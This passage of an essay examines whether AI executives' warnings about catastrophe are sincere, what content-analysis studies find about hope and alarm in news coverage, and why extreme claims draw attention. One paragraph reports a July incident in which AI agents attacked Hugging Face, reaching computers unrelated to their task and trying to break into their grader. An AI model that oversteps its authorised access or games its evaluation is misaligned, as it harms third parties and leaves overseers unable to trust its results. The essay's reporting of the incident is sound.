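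Baum also allowed for the reverse strategy, in which a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. By 2026 some companies were playing down the risk and others were stressing it, so profit could explain Huang's reassurance as easily as Amodei's alarm.

### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

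Coxon wrote that the fears of people in the industry were not "a marketing stunt". Both a sincere person and a marketer would say that, so the denial is almost no evidence that the fears are sincere.

Private statements are better evidence of what a speaker believes than public ones, because the speaker has less to gain from them. Baum recalls that ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. If internal messages showed that AI executives who predict catastrophe in public laugh about it in private, the marketing argument would be much stronger. Coxon's testimony is evidence against that argument, but it concerns many employees and doesn't show what any particular executive thinks.

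Actions that require a sacrifice are also informative, provided the sacrifice is large enough. A speaker who is only pretending to be sincere will still make a sacrifice if it is smaller than the gain from pretending. Three executives endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but as the column in The New Indian Express observes, endorsements that name no rate of progress require no sacrifice. OpenAI went further by pausing the training of new models after the July incident, though it later resumed, and by cancelling the release of a model that had failed its safety tests. Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety.

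In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Rough arithmetic shows why the delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, or roughly $0.9 billion a week. Six weeks without revenue would therefore have cost about $5.3 billion, and a delay in training doesn't stop a company from selling its existing models. If a reputation for safety added 1% to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would be worth $15 billion, so a purely strategic company could rationally accept the delay. But falling six weeks behind could cost far more if rivals took the lead, and outsiders can't easily estimate that cost.

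Karpf points out that Amodei did not postpone Anthropic's sale of shares. As Karpf argues, this suggests that commercial ambition outweighed Amodei's concern, but it doesn't show that the concern was insincere. Amodei thinks careful companies need to be among the leaders in order to influence the rest, and leading costs a great deal of money. He could believe this theory even though it is convenient for a chief executive.

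Another test is whether people held their views before they could profit from them. Amodei published research on the risks of AI in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, so it is unlikely that he invented the danger to sell shares ten years later. His earlier work is weaker evidence about the timing and wording of a particular essay, since a person can sincerely hold a belief for years and choose the most profitable moment to repeat it.

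The laws that a speaker supports may be the most useful evidence of motive. Amodei's later proposals would let the government block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release. They also include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would restrain the fastest company most. This is some evidence of sincerity, but the limit could also make it harder for slower companies to catch up. If Amodei supported a version of the limit that would clearly end Anthropic's lead, the regulatory capture argument would be hard to maintain.

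### If somebody proved the motive

If a leaked memo showed that Anthropic had planned its warnings to raise its share price, readers should stop treating Amodei's alarm as evidence of danger. But they would commit the genetic fallacy if they concluded from the memo that AI is safe.

The memo would matter more for some parts of his essay than for others. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the whole internet. Readers who can't assess that forecast have to rely partly on his judgement, which a proven motive would give them good reason to distrust. He also cited the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. METR's investigation found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them. Critics may distrust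 METR because of its ties to Anthropic, but a competitor's agents carried out the attack and Hugging Face discovered it independently, so its importance doesn't depend on why Amodei mentioned it.

The tobacco companies' motive is no longer in doubt. Their interest in selling cigarettes was an excellent reason to ignore their reassurances, but it took medical research to show that smoking causes cancer.

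## What studies of news coverage have measured about hope and alarm

Critics of the media often assume that coverage of AI swings between salvation and doom. Testing this requires measuring the coverage rather than examining the motives of Amodei or Trump. Fewer than 3% of articles in a sample of 42,853 from 27 countries, published between 2022 and 2024, mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Other researchers found much more fear, or found drama where they had expected hype, partly because they measured different things.

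### How content analysis works

Researchers who count what many texts contain usually select the texts by searching a database for certain words, and the choice of words affects the result. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, collected only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", which leaves out reports that mention only ChatGPT. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched for 41 terms, including "virtual reality" and "driverless car", so their sample can include articles that nobody would expect to mention superintelligence.

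The researchers then write rules for classifying each text. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) included an article only if its title or first paragraph discussed AI. Three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article, such as whether it stressed benefits or costs and whom it quoted.

Two people can read the same article differently, so researchers have several coders classify some of the same texts and check how often they agree. A simple percentage is misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 5% of articles as being about extinction. If they picked the articles at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time, nearly always because both had answered no. A statistic called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for such lucky agreement:

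*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders did no better than chance. If two coders disagreed on 5% of the articles, and chance alone would make them disagree on 9.5%, alpha would be only about 0.47. The coders Vicsek and colleagues trained generally scored above 0.80, which is good. But two people can agree perfectly on how to apply a bad definition, so a high alpha doesn't show that a category is sensible.

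Coding by hand is slow, so researchers with large samples use software. The simplest kind counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. This is fast and consistent but ignores context. A report about software that detects tumours early might contain "cancer", "fear" and "death" and still be good news. Language models take account of context but also make mistakes. Researchers measure these by comparing the software's labels with human ones. Precision is the proportion of the software's labels that are correct. Recall is the proportion of texts in a category that the software correctly identifies.

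These scores depend on the texts used for the test. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines, reports that one program correctly flagged 324 of 385 fear-inducing headlines and wrongly flagged 70 of 386 others. Its precision, the share of flagged headlines that were fear-inducing, was 82%, but half the headlines in the test were fear-inducing, compared with about 11% in an ordinary sample. Among 1,000 ordinary headlines, the same program would correctly flag about 90 and wrongly flag about 162, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. This problem doesn't affect the study's estimate of how many headlines induce fear, because that estimate comes from human coders.

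### Volume, valence, risks and headlines

People who argue about the media often confuse four measures. Volume is the number of articles about AI. Valence is whether an article presents AI as mainly beneficial or mainly harmful. The third measure is the share of articles that name a particular risk, such as extinction or job losses. The fourth is prominence, which is whether the risk appears in the headline or only late in the article.

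These measures can move in different directions. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year and 400 the next, and 5 of them mention extinction in the first year and 12 in the second. Regular readers will see extinction mentioned more than twice as often, although its share of the articles has fallen from 5% to 3%. If most of the additional articles are about job losses, valence will have become more negative even though the share mentioning extinction fell. And if editors put extinction in the headlines of 10 of the 12 articles, people who only skim headlines will notice it more than you would expect from its share.

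The volume of coverage has grown. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* includes 11,208 headlines from 2021, 13,952 from 2022 and 34,527 from 2023. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024 and found that coverage grew from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, declined for a few years, and then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Someone who remembers reading far more warnings in 2023 than in 2021 may therefore be right, even if warnings did not grow as a share of coverage.

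The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to the monitor's page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, privacy, child safety and synthetic media. Some themes gained attention relative to the others, some lost it, and some attracted it intermittently. Because the monitor covers incidents and hazards, it better measures attention to concrete harms than attention to predictions about superintelligence.

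### Extinction in 42,853 articles

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos measured how often news articles name particular risks. They searched GDELT, a database of world news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found about 1.2 million links. They kept only those from national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, which left 163,314. They couldn't read most of these because of paywalls and missing pages, so the final set was 42,853 articles, about 43% of them from the United States.

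The language model GPT-4o identified articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and summarised every negative effect in each. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles, or 38% of the sample. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, with an alpha of 0.97, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. Allaham and colleagues report results for the six broad categories that the model was best at finding. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their percentages.

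| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect | Approximate number of articles | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% | 8,250 | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 5,370 | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 2,320 | 5.4% |
| Content safety, such as hate speech and sexual images | 8.3% | 1,350 | 3.2% |
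| Existential | 7.24% | 1,180 | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 300 | 0.7% |

Existential risks thus appeared in about 1,180 articles. That is 7.24% of the articles on AI's harms and 2.8% of all the articles on AI, which include business news and articles about driverless cars. Even among the articles on harms, societal risks were seven times as common as existential ones.

The category also covers more than extinction, including the collapse of civilisation, loss of control over AI systems and AI that works against human interests. An article could count if it mentioned such a threat in a single sentence, so the figures probably overstate how many articles were mainly about the end of humanity. But existential risks appeared almost four times as often as environmental ones, although AI's demand for electricity and water was already a problem. Allaham and colleagues reasonably describe existential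 risks as a small but not insignificant part of the coverage.

GPT-4o was better at recognising existential risks than most other kinds. Of the 38 summaries that the human coders had put in this category, it found about 36, and it wrongly added about 12 others (recall 0.95, precision 0.75). If the same rates apply to the whole sample, the number of articles should be roughly 930 instead of 1,180, or 2.2% of the total. This correction is rough, because 38 cases are few and the error rates were measured on summaries, not whole articles. But the main result would hold even if the true number were twice the published one, because existential risks would still appear in only about 5.5% of the sample.

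The instructions that the researchers printed mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness and transparency, which is their definition of ethical risks. The model seems to have used the category's name rather than its definition, since otherwise it could hardly have found nearly all the cases that the human coders identified.

The sample is a more serious limitation, because it under-represents paywalled newspapers and includes no non-English articles and no country in Latin America. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* gives some idea of coverage elsewhere. It covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and found a strong emphasis on education, professional roles, governance and social inclusion. Coverage of these themes can still be alarmed, but the themes are far from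 apocalyptic.

### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues found that existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles on AI's harms in outlets rated as right-biased and 6.8% of those in left-biased outlets. This is somewhat surprising because politicians on the American right have been among the loudest critics of AI "doomers". Environmental risks appeared in 0.7% of the articles in right-biased outlets and 2.4% of those in left-biased outlets. Outlets at both political extremes reported more risks than those rated least biased.

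Some of the regional differences are less reliable. In Australia and New Zealand, existential risks appeared in 23.1% of articles from right-biased outlets, the highest figure in the study. But the sample contains very few of these articles, and 3 out of 13 would give the same percentage. The difference between Europe, at 9.0%, and North America, at 6.7%, is based on far more articles.

The same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, looked more closely at politics in a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They analysed 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The 27-country sample has exactly the same number of articles from those countries and covers the same period. The two papers therefore appear to describe the same articles, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

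It sorts the risks differently, using seven categories from a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". In the United States, 20.0% of the articles on AI's harms named a risk in this category. Because the category also includes unreliable chatbots, this figure does not measure alarm about runaway machines alone.

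Examples from Allaham and colleagues partly explain the difference between left and right. When American left-biased outlets wrote about AI safety, they tended to describe weak safeguards, such as ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass, while right-biased outlets wrote more about mass harm, loss of control and extinction. Both also raised concerns unrelated to extinction. Right-biased outlets complained that AI favoured the left, for example when Google's Gemini depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour, and left-biased outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content and discriminate against black Americans.

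### Benefits, costs and disappointment

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen studied 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The articles show how these newspapers wrote about AI before it became a daily subject. Benefits were more pronounced in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The remaining 17% had no dominant side or mentioned neither.

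This lead for benefits depends heavily on the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the articles. Of those, 58% stressed benefits and 27% stressed costs. More articles stressed costs than benefits in the New York Times (43% to 38%) and the Washington Post (50% to 29%). If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

Who the journalists quoted made an even larger difference. Vicsek and colleagues divided the people quoted into those with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had helped develop it, and everyone else.

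| People quoted | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The quotations may not have caused the whole difference, because the choice of story could explain both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch is likely to call the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest is more likely to call a lawyer. Journalists could also counter a company's enthusiasm without quoting anyone else. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Few articles quoted outside critics. Of the 208 articles, 8 quoted an activist, while 155 quoted someone from a company.

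Vicsek and her colleagues also looked for rhetoric of hype and disappointment. They defined hype rhetoric as extremely positive or grandiose expectations, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity. Disappointment rhetoric describes how AI has fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, and disappointment was more common than hype. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry, whereas some articles were about disappointment from the headline on. The New York Times, for instance, described IBM's Watson, once famous for winning a television quiz, as a lesson in hubris.

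The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. About a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, and a similar share mentioned problems of power and regulation. Only five articles raised the fear of massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A Washington Post column about a Google chatbot came close, with the suggestion that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, somebody was often criticising them.

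Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present, which helps to explain why so few were apocalyptic. Apocalyptic rhetoric depends on predicting a final change, and only five articles were entirely about the future, four of which emphasised benefits. Of the 41% of articles that compared the present with the future, the great majority predicted that AI would improve in at least some respects.

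Vicsek and colleagues conclude that AI was not in a hype phase that year. They define hype as requiring both grandiose language and a rise in coverage, and coverage was below its 2019 peak. They coded only positive hype, and acknowledge that researchers studying the period after ChatGPT should include "doomsday hype", which combines high expectations of AI's abilities with catastrophic consequences. Their results are good evidence that the press has not always hyped AI, but they provide little evidence about the years when the warnings became famous.

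### Nearly seventy thousand headlines

*Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* concludes that AI headlines contain an "unreasonable level" of negativity and fear, but by its measures hope was at least as common as alarm. It analyzed 67,091 usable headlines from Google News, from November 2020 to February 2024. One program classified about 60% of them as positive and 40% as negative. Three others, which score text on a scale from negative to positive, gave averages close to neutral, two slightly positive and one slightly negative.

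The more useful figure is from 12,000 headlines classified by hand, of which the coders judged 1,284, or 10.7%, to be fear-inducing. They counted headlines that might cause worry or concern as well as fear, such as one reporting that OpenAI wanted to use funds from Microsoft to create AI as smart as humans. A reader might find that frightening, exciting or boring. The study also lists "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" among the phrases that promote fear, although companies often use them to reassure people.

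Even if every label is right, a rate of 10.7% doesn't show that the fear is unreasonable, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. The study begins by arguing that AI is no more dangerous than a mathematics textbook and that only the people who misuse it are dangerous. Anyone who accepts this will consider many of the frightening headlines excessive. But Yudkowsky and Hinton dispute it, and counting headlines can't settle the disagreement.

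In the other argument, the study suggests that frightening headlines may affect people out of proportion to their number, just as a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice kills whoever eats it. This may be true, but it is a claim about audiences rather than coverage, and it concedes that most headlines are not frightening.

Another problem is that the sample includes headlines from press-release services such as PR Newswire and from the corporate blogs of Microsoft and Nvidia, which have little reason to frighten anyone. Without them, the share of fear-inducing headlines would probably be higher. Headlines can also be more frightening than the articles beneath them. The study cites earlier research in which articles often tempered or contradicted their headlines, so a survey of headlines measures what skimmers see better than what journalists wrote.

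### Inevitability, hopes and fears

Some researchers focus less on how often a fear appears than on the kind of story journalists tell. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of articles published from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. They found fascination with ChatGPT, but also tension and uncertainty. The articles repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over that course. Magalhães and Smit therefore call the coverage a "technological drama".

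Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and climate change were a common theme in all three newspapers. This is compatible with the low figures that Allaham and colleagues report, because a theme can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small share of articles. The drama also differs from apocalyptic rhetoric because it leaves the ending open.

Magalhães still criticizes the journalists, saying that they served the interests of the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. He wanted them to give more space to people who call for radical resistance. Danaher's version of the doom argument depends on the premise that people cannot avoid building dangerous machines. A newspaper that treats AI's arrival as unstoppable makes that premise easier to accept, even if it never mentions extinction.

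In a 2023 review of research on how the media represent AI, Brause and colleagues found that economic and business angles predominate. This fits the large number of company sources in the American newspapers. It also suggests that an ordinary article about AI is more likely to be about a product or an investment than the fate of humanity.

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, a study of British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers, gives the most support to the idea of two dominant voices. It found that stories in which technology determines the future, whether happily or catastrophically, dominate over more nuanced accounts. The categories it counts are based on a list of hopes and fears by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. Their list pairs each hope with a fear, such as the hope that machines will free people from work with the fear that they will make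 people obsolete.

A coding scheme based on utopian and dystopian themes works well for comparing countries. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* reports that British and American newspapers focus on risks such as job losses, and that the differences between countries follow their political and economic stakes in AI. The scheme works less well for measuring how much coverage is extreme, because it gives coders more ways to record hope and fear than to record an article about software prices. A warning about redundancies is also much less dramatic than one about extinction, even if both count as dystopian. The study is therefore good evidence that hopes and fears structure the coverage, but weaker evidence that the coverage is apocalyptic.

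### A gloomier present and a brighter future

Paluch's thesis covers the longest period, from 2018 to 2024, so it can show whether the mood changed. It samples 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, excluding opinion pieces. A word-counting program scored each article's emotional tone, and a second score compared positive with negative words about the future.

Paluch expected both scores to rise. Instead, the tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while language about the future became more positive by 0.026 standard deviations a year. (A standard deviation measures how much the articles typically differ from one another.) Both changes were statistically reliable but small. Over seven years, the fall in tone adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an article of average tone at the start of 2018 would have been more positive than about 59% of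 articles at the end of 2024, compared with 50% if the tone had not changed.

Tone became less positive at similar rates in left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, while centrist outlets accounted for most of the growing optimism about the future. Journalists apparently wrote more cautiously about AI in general but more hopefully about its future. Vicsek and colleagues had used a different method and found a similar contrast, in articles that were sober about the present but mostly optimistic about the future. The growing optimism suggests that apocalyptic warnings had not taken over the news, since they should have made language about the future darker.

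Paluch also compared the 30 days before and after the release of three OpenAI models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 produced no significant change in the overall trend of either score, but the trend in tone turned upwards in left-wing and centrist outlets and downwards in right-wing ones. The only significant overall change was a decline in tone after GPT-3, which OpenAI announced on May 28, 2020. That decline may have had another cause. Minneapolis police had killed George Floyd three days earlier, and in June IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition to police forces, a grim AI story unrelated to GPT-3.

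The 30-day window also excludes the most famous warnings. The letter calling for a pause appeared four months after ChatGPT's release, and the statement on extinction appeared six months after. Paluch also left out opinion pieces, which include many of the articles in which people argue most fiercely about doom and hype.

### Does alarm dominate the news?

These studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. A headline about job losses can be fear-inducing in one study, a societal risk in another and a dystopian theme in a third, even if it doesn't mention extinction. This is how 10.7% of headlines can induce fear while 2.8% of articles mention an existential threat. The period matters too. Vicsek and colleagues read articles from a quiet year before ChatGPT, when reporters were more likely to complain that AI failed than to warn that it might take over.

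Fear of extinction or of machines escaping human control did not dominate news text in the years these studies measured. Broader worry was common, especially about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination, but so was enthusiasm. The grandest promises were also rare, at least in the three American newspapers. The four-country study is the main exception, and its categories make extremes easier to find.

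There is much less evidence about debunking. Disappointment rhetoric is the closest to it because it includes complaints about hype, but an article that calls Watson a failure is usually criticising a product. To measure how often journalists dismiss fear of AI as a religion or a sales pitch, researchers would need a category for such dismissals.

Averages over several years can also hide short periods of intense alarm. The 27-country sample covers 34 months. If every month had the same number of articles about AI, and existential risks appeared in 2% of them for 33 months and 30% for one month, the average would still be about 2.8%, so the published figure doesn't rule out such a month. May and June 2023, when the statement on extinction was in the news, would be obvious months to check.

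The same problem is greater for 2026. The article counts by Allaham, Vicsek, Paluch and their colleagues stop by the end of 2024, the headline study stops in February 2024, and the OECD published its report in February 2026. All of them predate the largest burst of alarm, which began in September 2026 with Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so they don't measure how much of that month's news was about extinction. A new count would also have to distinguish articles that share the alarm from those that only report it, because every story about Trump's "hoax" posts mentioned the destruction of humanity to report that he didn't believe in it.

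## Why the most extreme claims are heard most

A count of articles treats them all as equal, but readers give some far more attention than others. In the largest sample of news coverage, existential threats appeared in about 2.8% of articles on AI. If each of those articles had five times as many readers as an ordinary one, they would account for about 13% of all reading:

(0.028 × 5) / (0.028 × 5 + 0.972) ≈ 0.13.

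To account for half of all reading, each would need about 35 times as many readers as an ordinary article.

Some alarming articles about AI plausibly draw five times as many readers as hopeful ones. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the journalist Steve Rose reported in 2023 that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. The worst-case article's headline quoted Yudkowsky's remark that everyone on Earth "could fall over dead in the same second". A Financial Times essay about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. These are anecdotes, and writers seldom mention alarming articles that drew few readers.

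Extreme claims are more likely to gain a much larger advantage during a media storm, a sudden, large and sustained burst of coverage of one issue. Editors then publish reports they would have ignored a month earlier, because readers are already following the subject, and every reply to the original report becomes a story of its own. One such storm occurred in September 2026. But several habits of readers, reporters and politicians favour extreme claims even when there is no storm.

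### Clicks on bad news

The best evidence that readers prefer bad news comes from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story and showed them to visitors at random to see which drew the most clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, in which visitors saw 53,699 headlines a total of 205 million times. The competing headlines were for the same story, so its subject can't explain why some did better.

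In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. Visitors clicked on an average headline 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared. That is far too little to explain a fivefold difference in readership. The effect matters mainly because editors choose headlines every day. An editor who always keeps the headline with the most clicks will gradually publish more negative ones, even without preferring bad news.

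The results for particular emotions fit poorly with the popular theory that fear sells. Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though they had expected the opposite. Sad words increased clicks, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. A headline about human extinction is surely more frightening than sad. Upworthy's readers may have differed from people who follow news about AI, and a list of fearful words is a crude measure of how frightening a headline is. Still, the experiment supports a general preference for negative news rather than a specific one for frightening news.

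Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may do more to make people share a story than to make them click on it. Clicking is private, while sharing shows other people what someone cares about.

### Platforms and conflict

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) counted the Facebook and Twitter (now X) posts that linked to 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. After allowing for other differences between the articles, they estimated that users shared negative ones 1.91 times as much. Negative articles got 98% more posts on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter, or 61% more on Twitter when retweets were included.

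This study was observational, so an unmeasured feature of the negative articles, such as the importance of the events they described, could explain part of the difference. Earlier results were also mixed. Among Dutch articles, for example, a positive tone predicted sharing better than a negative one. But the estimates for all four newspapers were in the same direction on both platforms, which makes the general finding fairly convincing.

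Watson and colleagues compared political articles mainly about the side that a newspaper's readers tend to support with those mainly about its opponents. Negativity increased sharing more for articles about opponents in seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform, although only five of these results were statistically reliable.

If this applies to AI, a warning that accuses somebody should spread further than one that only describes a danger. The one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 accused nobody. In a 2026 thread, Coxon accused two named companies of "gambling with our lives", and the people who attacked Coxon in return also had a target. The contrast fits the theory, but the two warnings differed in many other ways.

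### Insiders and the "sceptics box"

Reporters who cannot judge a technical claim usually look for someone with credentials, and the most obvious credential is having built the technology. Even before ChatGPT, American newspapers quoted people from companies much more often than activists. On September 9, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton was asked on the BBC's Newsnight about Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and he called it "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect.

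The linguist Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", Prospect reports. She complained that journalists believe people in the industry, whether they predict wonders or disasters, and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Critics in that box appear as dissenting voices in stories about other people's claims, never in stories about their own concerns, which for Bender include the power that technology companies are gaining.

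Bender has a point that insiders' knowledge is limited. Someone who trains language models may know little about making biological weapons or defending a power grid. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. Marcus adds that journalists too rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing. But insiders are still the best sources on how fast their systems are improving, so ignoring them would also be a mistake.

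If people rely on insiders, the same claim should get more attention from a company's employee than from an outsider. This is roughly what happened, even though Coxon was a little-known 27-year-old researcher whose conclusion was milder than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who had published a book on the danger a year earlier.

Relying on insiders can also hide extreme views. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If so, the public heard a milder version of what insiders thought until some of them stopped being careful.

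### Two guests and no middle

A reporter who wants to be fair often quotes one person on each side. This produces false balance when the pairing misrepresents how evidence or opinion is distributed. For years, news programmes had a climate scientist debate someone who denied human-caused warming, although nearly all climate scientists accepted it.

AI experts have no such consensus, so false balance takes a different form. Suppose a programme invites one guest who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0% and another who puts it at 95%. A viewer who averages the two will get about 48%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Both guests may be honest and well informed, but together they would give a poor idea of what researchers think.

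Several critics say that coverage of AI presents only two extremes. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender complains that the media let people decide only whether the all-powerful machines are good or bad, and that nobody looks for a middle position. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and machines of war. Freethink, which is much friendlier to the industry, also criticises the choice between utopia and dystopia.

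Critics with very different politics complain that journalists pair extremes, so the complaint is probably partly true. But none of them counted how often this happens, and some of the best-known interviews of September 2026 don't fit the pattern. Anderson Cooper of CNN, for example, questioned Coxon without an opponent.

The word "middle" is also misleading. A person halfway between Altman and Yudkowsky might think that superintelligence is coming and that its effects are uncertain. Bender rejects the assumption, which Altman and Yudkowsky share, that companies have built superintelligent machines or are about to. Framing the debate as one between optimists and pessimists about superintelligence leaves only the label "scepticism" for her view, which groups her with executives who think AI will be both powerful and safe.

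### A number without its uncertainty

A probability fits into a headline more easily than the reasons for it. Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the risk was greater than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that this was not Anthropic's official position and that Hubinger later described the risk from today's models as low. The headline of a local news report by Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "greater than 10%" to 10%. This made the estimate look more exact but a little less alarming, so losing the uncertainty doesn't always exaggerate the danger. Maxwell's summary also mentioned that current risks are low.

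A more serious problem is that a percentage makes speculation look precise, which Bareis and colleagues also noticed in academic papers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that most people assume a figure from Anthropic's head of alignment science is an expert estimate. Big Technology calls such figures guesswork that a percentage makes "seem math-based". However, describing the risk in words would still involve guesswork, and listeners could not tell whether a speaker who said "serious risk" meant 1% or 50%.

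Different audiences also interpret the same number differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI lab, a 10% risk can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside compare the figure with risks they know. Few would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

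Amodei raised another objection when Cooper asked for his estimate. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* reports that he said a single figure makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. Suppose, for example, that the risk is close to zero if companies proceed carefully and 40% if they race, with a one-in-four chance that they race. The overall risk is then 10%. Someone who hears only that figure may think the outcome is a matter of chance, although nearly all the danger comes from a decision that people have yet to make. Amodei's objection is less persuasive because he had given a figure of 25% the year before.

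### Party badges

Once politicians take sides, people can come to hold an opinion about AI partly to show which group they belong to. On September 14, Trump dismissed the danger of AI, and Vice President J. D. Vance told Americans not to be afraid and called the companies' request for regulation a potential "Trojan horse". According to The Indian Express (2026), the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, replied that the danger was real whatever Trump thought, and Democrats saw Trump's refusal to act as a weakness they could use in the November elections.

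Debunking suits this kind of dispute because it requires no knowledge of AI, only of who is speaking and which side they are on. When Time magazine published a cover story about AI that improves itself, Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) devoted much of its reply to the political sympathies of people who fund journalism about AI. The reply concedes that these sympathies don't necessarily make the concerns unfounded, but a reader who already distrusts the funders may not need any other reason to dismiss the story. The same thing happens on the left. Talking Points Memo noticed mostly left-leaning critics of AI reflexively dismissing Coxon's warning as more deception from a rich industry, and thought this response fit too easily with what its readers already assumed.

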